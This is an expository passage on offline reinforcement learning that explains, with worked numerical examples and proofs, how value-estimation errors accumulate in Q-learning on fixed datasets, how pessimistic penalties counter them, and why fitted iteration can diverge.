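# How Errors Accumulate in Pessimistic Offline Q-Learning

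## Learning action values from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent repeatedly acts, receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation, and the goal is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most algorithms in the field learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions that another decision-maker produced earlier.

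Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. It can run on a fixed dataset with almost no change, but it often performs poorly. Each estimate depends on other estimates, so a mistake about one action spreads to the actions that lead up to it, and there is no new experience to correct it. Pessimistic versions lower the estimates that are based on little data. This limits the damage from such mistakes but sometimes undervalues good actions.

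### Values, backups and greedy policies

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each next state s′, an average reward r(s,a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s.

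A reward that arrives t steps from now counts with weight γ^t. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give the standard definitions of the two value functions:

V^π(s) = the expected sum of γ^t r_t, starting at s and following π

Q^π(s,a) = the same sum, but taking action a first and following π afterwards

The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed this sum, which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

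Some policy π* achieves the highest possible value at every state. Its value functions are V* and Q*. An agent needs only Q* to act optimally, because it can choose the action with the largest Q* value at each state. A policy that chooses actions this way using any Q-function, correct or not, is called greedy with respect to that function.

To find Q*, one uses the true Bellman operator T, which turns one Q-function into another:

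(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′), with the sum running over next states s′

T sets the value of each action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action may lead to. Applying T once is called a backup. Value iteration starts from any Q₀ and repeats Q_{k+1} = TQ_k. If Q₀ is zero everywhere, Q_k holds the best expected discounted reward obtainable in k steps. The sequence approaches Q* because T is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two Q-functions by at least a factor of γ.

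Q-learning works from observed transitions, so it doesn't require P and r as value iteration does. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes versions that take one small step towards the backed-up value from versions that fit it fully before the next round. The latter are called fitted Q-iteration, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) treats as the theoretical prototype of the Q-learning used in practice. Each round is easy to analyse because it is an approximate application of T.

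### When the data stop arriving

In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy, π_β, is the policy that chose the recorded actions, and the data distribution, μ, is the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues make the common simplifying assumption that the pairs are independent draws from μ and that the rewards and next states come from the real process. Under this assumption, the recorded transitions are accurate, but the dataset is not guaranteed to cover all the state-action pairs the learner needs.

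In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes the data as a fixed log produced by assignments the analyst cannot change. There are good reasons to accept this restriction. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the data would come from real patients' histories and letting a half-trained policy experiment would be unacceptable. Jiang and Xie add that simulators are a poor alternative when the environment includes patients, students or customers, because people are hard to model accurately.

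Suboptimality, the measure of success, is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the learned policy, from the starting states. The learner cannot compute it from the dataset. It can only estimate values, and its estimates may be wrong for the very policy it has chosen.

### A safe action and a risky one

A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show this. Both actions lead back to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.9. "Safe" always gives a reward of 0.5, while "risky" gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The expected discounted return is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 for always playing safe and 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3 for always playing risky, so the best policy is to always play safe.

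The dataset holds 10,000 safe transitions and 2 risky ones. By chance, both risky transitions had a reward of 1, an outcome with probability 0.09. Every action returns to the single state, so the transitions are known and the learner only has to estimate the rewards. The average reward in the data is 0.5 for the safe action, which equals its true mean, and 1 for the risky action.

Plain value iteration with these averages, starting from zero, gives 0.5 for safe and 1 for risky after one backup. The second backup adds 0.9 × 1 to each immediate reward, giving 1.4 and 1.9. A third gives 2.21 and 2.71. The values converge to 9.5 and 10, so the greedy policy always plays risky. Its true value is 3, so its suboptimality is 5 − 3 = 2.

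| | Safe | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average reward in the dataset | 0.5 | 1 |
| True value of always choosing the action | 5 | 3 |
| Q*: choose it once, then act optimally | 5 | 4.8 |
| Limit of value iteration on the dataset | 9.5 | 10 |

The learned value in the safe column is too high by 4.5, even though 10,000 observations determine the safe reward exactly. The excess comes entirely from risky. The backup for safe includes the value of the best next action, and risky looks best in the data. Computing one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it carries an error arising from two transitions into a value estimated from 10,000.

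Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that overestimating every action's value by the same amount is harmless in itself, because the ranking of the actions does not change. In the example, the value of risky is too high by 5.2, which is 0.7 more than the error for safe. This changes the ranking because the true advantage of safe is only 0.2.

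### Why a maximum picks overestimates

The average of two risky rewards is an unbiased estimate of the risky action's mean reward. Over all possible datasets, it equals 1 with probability 0.09, 0.5 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.49, which averages to the true 0.3. The backup introduces bias by taking the larger of the two action estimates. That maximum averages 0.545, although the best true mean reward is 0.5. Overestimating the risky action can raise the maximum above 0.5, but underestimating it cannot lower the maximum below 0.5, because the backup then uses the safe action's estimate.

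Van Hasselt and colleagues show that errors from any source, such as random rewards or an inflexible model, can make the largest estimate too high. If m actions have equal true values and the estimates carry independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the largest estimate is too high by (m−1)/(m+1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. More actions also make a lucky record more likely. If each risky action in the example is tried twice, the probability that at least one shows a perfect record rises from 9% with one such action to about 85% with twenty.

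Uneven sampling makes the problem worse. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study a one-state problem in which each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 10,000 such rewards typically misses the true mean by 0.01, while a single reward typically misses it by 1. A greedy learner may therefore pick an action only because the dataset contains so few samples of it. The same data determine both the errors and the choice, so the learner tends to choose actions whose values are greatly overestimated. Jin, Yang and Wang call this effect spurious correlation.

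Choosing the action with the highest average reward can fail even when most of the dataset consists of good decisions. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem similar to the safe/risky one, in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and rarely tried actions give a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. They also prove more generally that, for any sample size of at least 500, there are one-state problems in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data on average, but choosing the action with the highest average reward still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward per decision.

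One known remedy is Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. This addresses the bias that comes from selecting and evaluating actions with the same noisy estimates, but it does little when the dataset itself is unrepresentative. If each half of the data contains one of the two risky transitions, both halves give an average of 1, so the learned value is again 10. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation by comparing the estimate with the true value of the greedy policy. For risky, the estimate is 10 and the true value is 3.

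### Distribution shift and out-of-distribution actions

An agent that could still act would correct its mistake fairly quickly. It would choose the risky action, collect mostly zeros, and see the average reward drop below 0.5 after an average of seven or eight more tries. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) make this point more generally in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*: an agent learning online tries the actions it overrates, and so collects the data that correct its estimates. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't collect new data, so it never makes that correction.

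An experiment with a simulated hopping robot tested how much it matters whether an agent chooses the actions it learns from. Two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same transitions, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. Since the data and the algorithm were identical, the most likely explanation is the mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the second agent's own policy.

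That mismatch is distribution shift: the learned policy visits states and takes actions with different frequencies from those in the data. It is nearly total in the safe/risky problem, where 99.98% of the data concern safe and the greedy policy never plays it. Levine and colleagues trace the difficulty to the goal of offline learning, which is to improve on the recorded behaviour. A policy that does so must act differently from that behaviour, so offline learning has to answer "what if" questions, whereas standard supervised learning assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

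Distribution shift can do harm even when the learner has no values to estimate. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state and imitates it, with an error rate of ε on states like those in the data. Over H steps, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows like H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the rate ε no longer applies and the mistakes continue. If the learner can also collect the states that its own policy visits, along with the correct actions for them, the bound improves to Hε.

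Q-learning is also prone to error because of the actions it considers in the backup. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, observe that the maximum in the backup runs over all actions at the next state, including out-of-distribution actions, which the dataset rarely or never contains at that state. A neural network has to extrapolate the value of an action that never occurs in the data, and the result can be almost anything. When they trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot, the learned values became enormous while the actual returns were negative, and adding more recordings did not close the gap. Newer algorithms have not eliminated the problem, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that ordinary methods trained on a fixed dataset can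 fail catastrophically for this reason.

### Pessimism

The pessimistic approach judges each action by a value that it very probably reaches rather than by the best single guess. For one-state problems, Jiang and Xie describe the rule as choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the bottom of the range of average rewards that the data make plausible. That range is very wide for risky, which has only two rewards of 1, because even a true average of 0.22 would produce two such rewards in about one dataset out of twenty. The range is very narrow for safe, which has 10,000 identical rewards. Safe therefore has the higher lower bound, and the rule correctly chooses it.

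The same idea extends to problems with many states if the learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every backup. Jin and colleagues note that this penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed. The sign is reversed because an offline learner has reason to avoid the unfamiliar actions that an online learner has reason to try. Conservative Q-learning, a method designed for neural networks, lowers doubtful values without counting data.

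A pessimistic learner has the same information as any other learner trained on the same dataset. If the risky action always gave a reward of 1, the dataset would look the same, and the pessimistic learner would still choose the safe action, receiving a total reward of 5 instead of a possible 10.

How well any of these methods works depends on whether the repeated backups converge, how far the limit is from the true values, and how good the resulting policy is. In the example, the backups converge to 9.5 for safe and 10 for risky, which are off by 4.5 and 5.2, and the resulting policy loses 2. Doing well on one of these three criteria does not guarantee doing well on the others. If both risky transitions had given a reward of 0, the backups would still have converged, to 5 for safe and 4.5 for risky. The value of risky would still have been wrong, by 0.3, but the policy would have been optimal.

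## The Bellman operator built from data, and why iterating it converges

The convergence seen in the safe/risky problem holds for any dataset, however small or misleading, as long as the learner stores a separate value for each state-action pair. This is because the operator built from the data is a contraction with the same factor γ as the true operator. Simple uncertainty penalties preserve the contraction, but more refined ones need their own proof, and fitting a function approximator after each backup can destroy the contraction.

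### From counts to an operator

Let N(s,a) be the number of recorded transitions that start with action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) the number of those that end in s′. The dataset then supplies two estimates:

r̂(s,a) = the average recorded reward for (s,a)

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

The dataset Bellman operator T̂ puts them in the places of r and P:

(T̂Q)(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

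A learner can apply T̂ without constructing P̂ by averaging r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) over the recorded transitions from (s,a). One round of fitted Q-iteration does this when Q is a table, because the average of the targets minimizes the squared error.

If the dataset contains no transition from (s,a), the formulas divide zero by zero and the learner needs a convention. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the rewards are known and give each of the S states probability 1/S of coming next. The choice of convention does not affect convergence, but it can affect the policy. Suppose the safe/risky problem had a third action that did not appear in the dataset. With a default reward of 0, its learned value would be 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the lowest of the three. With a default reward of 1, it would be 10, tied with risky.

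Once every state-action pair has a reward and a distribution over next states, the estimates define a complete decision problem, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) call the empirical MDP in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. T̂ is the exact Bellman operator of this MDP, so it has all the general properties of Bellman operators.

### Why each backup shrinks distances

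The max-norm distance between two Q-functions, D = ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, is the largest absolute difference between them at any state-action pair. We claim that backing up both functions once leaves them at most γD apart.

Both backups add the same reward r̂(s,a), so it cancels in the difference:

(T̂Q₁)(s,a) − (T̂Q₂)(s,a) = γ · Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · [max Q₁(s′,·) − max Q₂(s′,·)]

The maximum does not expand distances. Let a₁ be the best action at s′ according to Q₁. The maximum of Q₂ at s′ is at least Q₂(s′,a₁), so

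max Q₁(s′,·) − max Q₂(s′,·) ≤ Q₁(s′,a₁) − Q₂(s′,a₁) ≤ D

Exchanging Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same bound in the other direction, so each bracket lies between −D and D.

Averaging does not expand distances either. The weights P̂(s′|s,a) are non-negative and add up to 1, and an average of numbers between −D and D is itself between −D and D. Multiplying by γ then leaves at most γD. This holds for every pair (s,a), and therefore

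‖T̂Q₁ − T̂Q₂‖ ≤ γ · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for the operator that evaluates one fixed policy, where the proof needs only the averaging and discounting steps. Adding the step for the maximum extends it to Q-learning. That step also works when the maximum is over only some of the actions, as in methods that restrict the backup to a set of policies.

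In the safe/risky problem, the learned limits, 9.5 and 10, exceed the true optimal values by 4.5 and 5.2, so D = 5.2. The largest true value is 5 and the largest learned value is 10, a difference of 5. Applying T̂ changes the true values to 5 and 5.5 but leaves the learned values at 9.5 and 10. The distance is now 4.5, which is below the guaranteed upper bound of 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68.

The proof requires only that each row of P̂ be a probability distribution, not that r̂ or P̂ be accurate. The default for missing pairs is therefore harmless here.

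### The limit and the number of backups

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction like T̂ has exactly one fixed point, a Q-function that T̂ leaves unchanged, and repeated backups approach it from any starting point. Each backup changes the values by at most γ times as much as the one before, so the changes have a finite sum and the sequence converges. To see that the fixed point is unique, suppose there were two, a distance D apart. A backup would leave both unchanged, but it must also bring them within γD of each other, so D = 0.

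Write Q̂ for the fixed point. After k backups,

‖Q_k − Q̂‖ ≤ γ^k · ‖Q₀ − Q̂‖

In the safe/risky problem, the starting values of zero are at most 10 away from the limit. The distance is 9 after one backup, then 8.1, then 7.29, so the bound holds with equality. Chi and colleagues show that reaching an accuracy of ε takes at most about log(‖Q₀ − Q̂‖/ε) / (1−γ) backups, where log is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 70 backups, though 66 are enough. For the same ε with γ = 0.99 and a starting distance of 100, it gives 922. The number of backups grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon.

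We can bound the distance to Q̂ without knowing Q̂. If the last backup changed no entry by more than ε, the later ones can change an entry by at most γε, γ²ε and so on, so the current values are within γε/(1−γ) of Q̂. In the example, where γ = 0.9, the third backup changes both values by 0.81. The bound is then 9 × 0.81 = 7.29, which is exactly the remaining distance.

### Penalties that leave the proof intact

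A pessimistic operator subtracts a penalty b(s,a) from each backup. If the penalty depends only on the counts, it is the same for Q₁ and Q₂, so it cancels when one backup is subtracted from the other, as the reward does. The operator is then T̂ with r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) as the reward, so it is still a γ-contraction.

A large penalty can make an estimated value negative, which is impossible for a true value if no reward is negative. Algorithms therefore often replace negative estimates with zero. This truncation cannot increase the distance between two estimates. For example, 3 and −2 are 5 apart, but after truncation they become 3 and 0, which are 3 apart. Capping the estimates from above cannot increase the distance either.

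### A penalty that depends on the current values

Some penalties change from one backup to the next. An error in P̂ does little damage if all the possible next states have similar values, because the average is then almost the same whichever state is more likely. It matters much more if the values differ widely. Li and colleagues therefore base their penalty on the variance of the next state's value under P̂, written Var(V), where V(s′) is the largest Q-value at s′. With N the total number of transitions, δ a small allowed probability of failure, c a constant and L = log(N/((1−γ)δ)), the penalty is

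b(s,a;V) = min{ max{ √(cL · Var(V) / N(s,a)), 2cL / ((1−γ)N(s,a)) }, 1/(1−γ) } + 5/N

The square root is a multiple of the standard deviation of the next value. The term after it is a floor, and 1/(1−γ) is a ceiling. If a pair is missing from the dataset, the floor is infinite, so the ceiling applies. The penalty then exceeds the highest possible value, and truncation sets the result to zero. The default of equally likely next states therefore does not affect the outcome under this algorithm.

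Since V depends on Q, the penalties for Q₁ and Q₂ do not cancel. The standard deviation alone could even prevent contraction. Ignoring the small 5/N, the penalty without its floor and ceiling is k times the standard deviation, where k = √(cL/N(s,a)). Suppose an action has a reward of 1 and leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth x. The average next value and the standard deviation are both x/2. With γ = 0.9 and k = 4, the penalised backup is 1 + 0.45x − 2x = 1 − 1.55x. Raising x from 0 to 0.6 lowers the backup from 1 to 0.07, so a difference of 0.6 becomes a difference of 0.93. Truncation does not help because both results are positive.

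The floor rules this out, because the standard-deviation term exceeds it only if the standard deviation is greater than 2k/(1−γ), which is 80 in this example. Values between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation above 5, so the penalty is a constant.

The full proof has two parts, the first of which shows that raising the value of a next state never lowers the penalised backup. If V(s′) rises by a small amount h, the discounted average rises by γ · P̂(s′|s,a) · h. When the floor or the ceiling applies, the penalty does not change. When the standard-deviation term applies, the penalty rises by at most

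k · P̂(s′|s,a) · (V(s′) − average) / (standard deviation) · h

The difference V(s′) − average is at most 1/(1−γ), and the standard deviation is greater than 2k/(1−γ), so this increase is at most half of P̂(s′|s,a) · h. The rise in the average exceeds this increase whenever γ is at least 1/2.

For the second part, let D be the distance between Q₁ and Q₂, so that Q₁ ≤ Q₂ + D everywhere. By the first part, the penalised backup of Q₁ is nowhere larger than that of Q₂ + D. Adding D to every value raises the average but does not change the variance or the penalty, so the penalised backup of Q₂ + D exceeds that of Q₂ by γD. Exchanging Q₁ and Q₂ gives the other direction, so the two backups differ by at most γD. Truncation does not increase this distance.

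The resulting lemma by Li and colleagues covers γ ≥ 1/2, rewards between 0 and 1, and Q-functions with entries between 0 and 1/(1−γ). On these functions, the pessimistic operator is a γ-contraction with a unique fixed point. The condition on γ excludes only problems with an effective horizon of less than two steps.

A second lemma shows that, starting from zero, the distance to the pessimistic fixed point after τ backups is at most γ^τ/(1−γ). Reaching an accuracy of 1/N therefore takes at most log(N/(1−γ)) / log(1/γ) backups, rounded up. For a dataset the size of the safe/risky one, with N = 10,002 transitions and γ = 0.9, the bound is 110 backups. The iterates never exceed the fixed point, because zero is below it and each backup preserves the order. Stopping early can therefore only make the estimates more pessimistic.

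These results rely on using the same data in every round. The earlier version of the algorithm, by Rashidinejad and colleagues, splits the dataset into batches and uses a new one for each backup. Each batch defines a contraction with a different fixed point, so the iterates have no single point to converge to, although the influence of the starting values still shrinks by a factor of γ each round. Li and colleagues reuse the whole dataset and get a single limit, but this makes it harder to prove how much data the method needs.

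### Contraction without a discount factor

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, an agent pays a cost at each step until it reaches a goal state, and it tries to minimize the expected total cost. The operator now takes a minimum over actions instead of a maximum. This minimum and the averaging step still do not expand distances between value estimates, but there is no discount factor to shrink them. Suppose an action costs 1 and led back to the same state every time it occurs in the data. Evaluating a policy that always chooses this action adds 1 to the estimate in every round, so the estimate grows without bound.

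*Offline Stochastic Shortest Path* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) solves this by altering the estimated transitions. For a pair with n recorded transitions, it multiplies the observed frequencies by n/(n+1) and assigns the remaining probability of 1/(n+1) to the goal. Since the cost from the goal is zero, a backup for that pair leaves at most n/(n+1) of the largest difference between two value functions. The operator that evaluates a fixed policy is therefore a contraction whose factor is the largest n/(n+1) in the dataset. If the looping action above has 9 recorded transitions, its estimated cost converges to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Pairs missing from the data are modelled as leading straight to the goal at the lowest possible cost.

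The added probability has the same effect as discounting. Yin and colleagues point out that a discounted problem is equivalent to one where the agent moves to an artificial goal with probability 1−γ at every step. In their method the counts set this probability, so the guaranteed convergence slows as the amount of data grows. With 10,000 transitions for the most common pair, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in error after about 23,000 backups, compared with 22 at γ = 0.9.

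Their pessimistic algorithm for finding a good policy has a weaker guarantee. It adds a variance-based penalty to the costs and moves a probability of 1/(n_max+1) to the goal for every recorded pair, where n_max is the largest count. The argument about adding a constant fails here because the goal's value must stay at zero, and raising all the other values changes the variance. Yin and colleagues instead add up how strongly a backup responds to each next value. If the probability of reaching the goal is p, the average contributes 1−p and the penalty at most p(1−p), for a total of at most 1−p². The contraction factor is therefore 1 − 1/(n_max+1)². For the same count of 10,000, the bound is about 230 million backups per tenfold reduction.

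### Where the argument stops: fitting a function

All of these proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. In large problems, the learner instead uses a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. After each backup, a regression step fits the function to the backed-up values in the data. The backup is still a contraction, but the regression can increase distances again, so repeating the two steps is not guaranteed to converge.

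A two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy from 1997 shows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) uses it to build intuition. The function has a single parameter w and assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and w = 0 represents them perfectly. Each state has only one action, the first state leads to the second, and the dataset contains only transitions from the first state.

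The backup for the first state gives 0 + γ · 2w. The regression has one target and one parameter, so it fits the target exactly:

w ← 2γw

At γ = 0.9, w is multiplied by 1.8 in every round. Starting from 1, it grows to 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83 in the first three rounds and exceeds 357 after ten. It grows even though the data contain no noise, the function can represent the correct answer, and the regression error is zero in every round.

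The backup itself behaves as the theorem requires. The functions with w = 0 and w = 1 are 2 apart, at the second state, and their backups at the first state are 1.8 apart. Fitting the value 1.8 at the first state then raises the second state's value to 3.6, and there are no data at that state to correct it. Small learning steps do not prevent this growth. The 2018 paper shows that they change w in proportion to (2γ−1)w, which also moves w away from zero whenever γ exceeds 1/2.

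Data from the second state can stop the growth. Suppose that the second state always leads back to itself and that a fraction p of the data comes from the first. Both states then have the target 1.8w, and least squares gives

w ← 1.8w · (2−p) / (4−3p)

With p = 1/2, w still grows by 8% per round, and w shrinks only if p is below one third. An agent collecting its own data would pass through the first state once and then stay in the second, so its p would be close to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar two-state example with 99% of the data on one state, where the estimates also grow exponentially even though the true values are zero.

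Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a different policy the deadly triad. Removing any one of them stops the divergence in the example. A table would keep the second state's value separate, actual returns would immediately give a target of zero, and the agent's own data would make w shrink. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that standard value learning with a linear function is guaranteed to converge when the data come from the policy being evaluated, and attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods typically not minimising a fixed objective.

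Offline Q-learning with a neural network has all three ingredients but need not diverge. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) compares how much an update moves the predictions for the recorded pairs with how much it moves those for the greedy next actions, multiplied by γ. Divergence becomes possible when the second effect is stronger. In the two-state example, it exceeds the first by 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The balance depends on the function's design, and the same paper finds that a normalisation layer produces convergence in Baird's counterexample, an older linear problem known for divergence.

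### What the limit represents

With a table, the iteration is certain to converge, but it converges to the values implied by the dataset rather than the environment's true values. The values 9.5 and 10 are exactly right for a problem in which risky always gives a reward of 1, and another thousand backups would only bring the estimates closer to them.

The contraction factor also does not depend on the number of risky transitions. It is 0.9 with two transitions or two million, so fast and stable convergence is not evidence that the data are adequate. The distance between the limit and the true values depends on the error that each backup introduces and on how later backups pass it on.

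## How per-iteration errors form a geometric sum

Each backup on a dataset multiplies the existing error by γ and adds a new error. If no backup adds more than ε, the total error after any number of backups k stays below ε/(1−γ) plus γ^k times the starting error. Choosing actions by the resulting values can multiply the error by another factor of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

### What goes wrong in one backup

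The per-iteration error compares what the learner has after round k with the exact backup of what it had before:

ε_k = Q_k − TQ_{k−1}

It has one entry for each state-action pair, and ‖ε_k‖ is the largest of them in absolute value. For a learner that stores a table and applies T̂ exactly, the error comes only from the sample. A learner that fits a function has two further sources of error. Let g_k be the closest approximation to TQ_{k−1} that the function class contains, and f_k the function in the class that best fits the recorded targets. Then

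ε_k = (Q_k − f_k) + (f_k − g_k) + (g_k − TQ_{k−1})

The three brackets are the optimisation error, the sampling error and the approximation error.

In the safe/risky problem, the sampling error is the 0.7 by which the two lucky rewards overstate the risky action's mean. There would also be an approximation error if the function class had to give both actions the same value. Safe makes up 99.98% of the data, so the best shared value would be almost exactly the backup for safe, which is 0.2 too high for risky. More data would not reduce this error.

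An optimisation error arises when the learner stops before it reaches the best fit. If it moves each table entry only a tenth of the way to its target, its first estimate for risky is 0.1 instead of 1. In a table, this error disappears as the values settle and only slows convergence, from a factor of 0.9 per round to 0.99, but in a neural network it is not guaranteed to disappear.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error for fitted Q-iteration that reuses one dataset in every round. They assume that the regression finds the exact best fit, which removes the optimisation error. Let n be the number of transitions, |F| the number of functions in the class, V_max the largest possible value, and L = log(|F|²/δ). With probability at least 1−δ, the average of ε_k² over the data distribution is at most

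56·V_max²·L/(3n) + √(32·V_max²·L·ε_F/n) + ε_F

Here ε_F is the worst squared approximation error for the backup of any function in the class. The first term comes from sampling, the last from the function class, and the middle one from both. None of them depends on k, so later rounds are no less accurate than earlier ones. A larger class does not always reduce ε_F, because the class must also approximate the backup of every added function.

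### The recursion

Write e_k = ‖Q_k − Q*‖ for the distance to the true optimal values. Since Q* = TQ*,

Q_k − Q* = ε_k + (TQ_{k−1} − TQ*)

The true operator is a γ-contraction, so the bracket is at most γ·e_{k−1} in size, and

e_k ≤ ‖ε_k‖ + γ·e_{k−1}

Applying this twice gives e₂ ≤ ‖ε₂‖ + γ‖ε₁‖ + γ²e₀. After K rounds,

e_K ≤ γ^K · e₀ + Σ γ^(K−k) · ‖ε_k‖, with the sum running from k = 1 to K

If every ‖ε_k‖ is at most ε, the sum is at most ε(1−γ^K)/(1−γ), which is less than ε/(1−γ). *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) derives the same inequality for state values. Chen and Jiang obtain the same factor for errors weighted by how often policies visit each state-action pair.

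The length of training therefore matters much less than the horizon. At γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 9.9997 after 100 backups and can never exceed 10. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the limit to 100. Multi-step backups reduce the sum because each one multiplies the old errors by a higher power of γ.

The limit holds only if the per-iteration errors stay bounded. In the two-state example where fitting made w grow by 80% per round, these errors grew in proportion to w, so the sum had no limit either.

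An error in the last iteration counts in full. At γ = 0.9, an error from ten iterations earlier counts for 35% of its size, and one from 22 iterations earlier counts for less than 10%. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) likewise find that errors in later iterations contribute more to the final loss. A learner with limited compute therefore has reason to fit the last iterations more carefully than the first.

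### The sum in the safe/risky problem

Consider the estimated value of always playing risky. Each backup on the dataset computes 1 + 0.9Q, where the true backup would be 0.3 + 0.9Q, so every round adds an error of exactly 0.7. If the estimate starts at the true value of 3, its excess after k backups is

0.7 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(k−1)) = 7 · (1 − 0.9^k)

The accumulated error is 0.7 after one backup, 4.56 after ten and 6.96 after fifty. Its limit is 0.7/(1−0.9) = 7, the difference between the learned value of 10 and the true value of 3.

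If the estimate starts at zero instead, the starting error of −3 offsets the excess at first. After three backups the estimate is 2.71, which is close to 3 only because the two errors nearly cancel. From the fourth backup on, the estimate is too high.

Q-learning on the same data also has an error of 0.7 for risky and none for safe in every round, so the general bound on its value error is 7. The actual error is smaller, at 5.2, because the true optimal values are for an agent that plays safe after its first action, which is worth more than continuing with risky.

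### Bounding the limit directly

The distance from the limit Q̂ of the dataset operator to Q* has a bound that does not involve the individual rounds. Both functions are fixed points, so Q̂ − Q* = T̂Q̂ − TQ*. Adding and subtracting T̂Q* gives

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖T̂Q̂ − T̂Q*‖ + ‖T̂Q* − TQ*‖ ≤ γ·‖Q̂ − Q*‖ + ‖T̂Q* − TQ*‖

and therefore

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≤ max |T̂Q* − TQ*| / (1−γ)

In the example, T̂ maps the true values 5 and 4.8 to 5 and 5.5, while T leaves them unchanged. The largest difference is 0.7, and the bound is again 7.

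This version needs the error of the dataset operator only at Q*, which does not depend on the data. For each state-action pair (s,a), T̂Q* is an average of N(s,a) independent terms with mean Q*(s,a), so standard concentration bounds apply. The per-iteration errors are harder to bound because Q_{k−1} is computed from the same transitions as T̂. Chen and Jiang handle this by proving their bound for all functions in the class F at once, which is why |F| appears in it.

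A similar argument bounds the error of any Q-function by its Bellman residual, which is the amount by which one true backup would change it:

‖Q − Q*‖ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖ / (1−γ)

The learner cannot compute this residual exactly, because it does not know T.

### Why repetition does not average the error out

Averaging over thousands of backups usually reduces random errors if each backup uses new data. Belomestny and colleagues analyse Q-learning with a simulator that draws a new next state for every state-action pair at every backup. Given all earlier backups, the noise in each new one has a mean of zero, so errors from different backups tend to cancel.

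On a fixed dataset, every backup uses the same two risky rewards. A learner that samples recorded transitions at random averages out its sampling noise, but its estimate approaches the dataset's average of 1 instead of the true mean of 0.3.

The average of two risky rewards has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the same average enters every backup, the discounted sum multiplies it by 10, so the learned value of always playing risky has a standard deviation of 3.2. If each backup instead uses two new rewards, the variances add with weights 1, 0.81, 0.81² and so on, and the standard deviation is only 0.74.

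Splitting a fixed dataset into one batch per backup makes the errors independent and therefore easier to analyse, but it also makes each error larger. In this calculation, the larger errors outweigh the benefit of independence. The accumulated error is typically 4% larger with separate batches than when using all the data for every backup if there are ten backups, and 63% larger if there are fifty.

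### From wrong values to a worse policy

A greedy policy can suffer from errors in both of the actions it compares. Suppose no entry of Q is more than e away from Q*. Let a be the greedy action at some state and a* the optimal one. Q ranks a at least as high as a*, so

Q*(s,a*) − Q*(s,a) ≤ [Q(s,a*) + e] − [Q(s,a) − e] ≤ 2e

Choosing a once and acting optimally afterwards therefore loses at most 2e. The policy can repeat such a choice at every step. If D is its largest loss from any state, then D ≤ 2e + γD, and

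D ≤ 2e / (1−γ)

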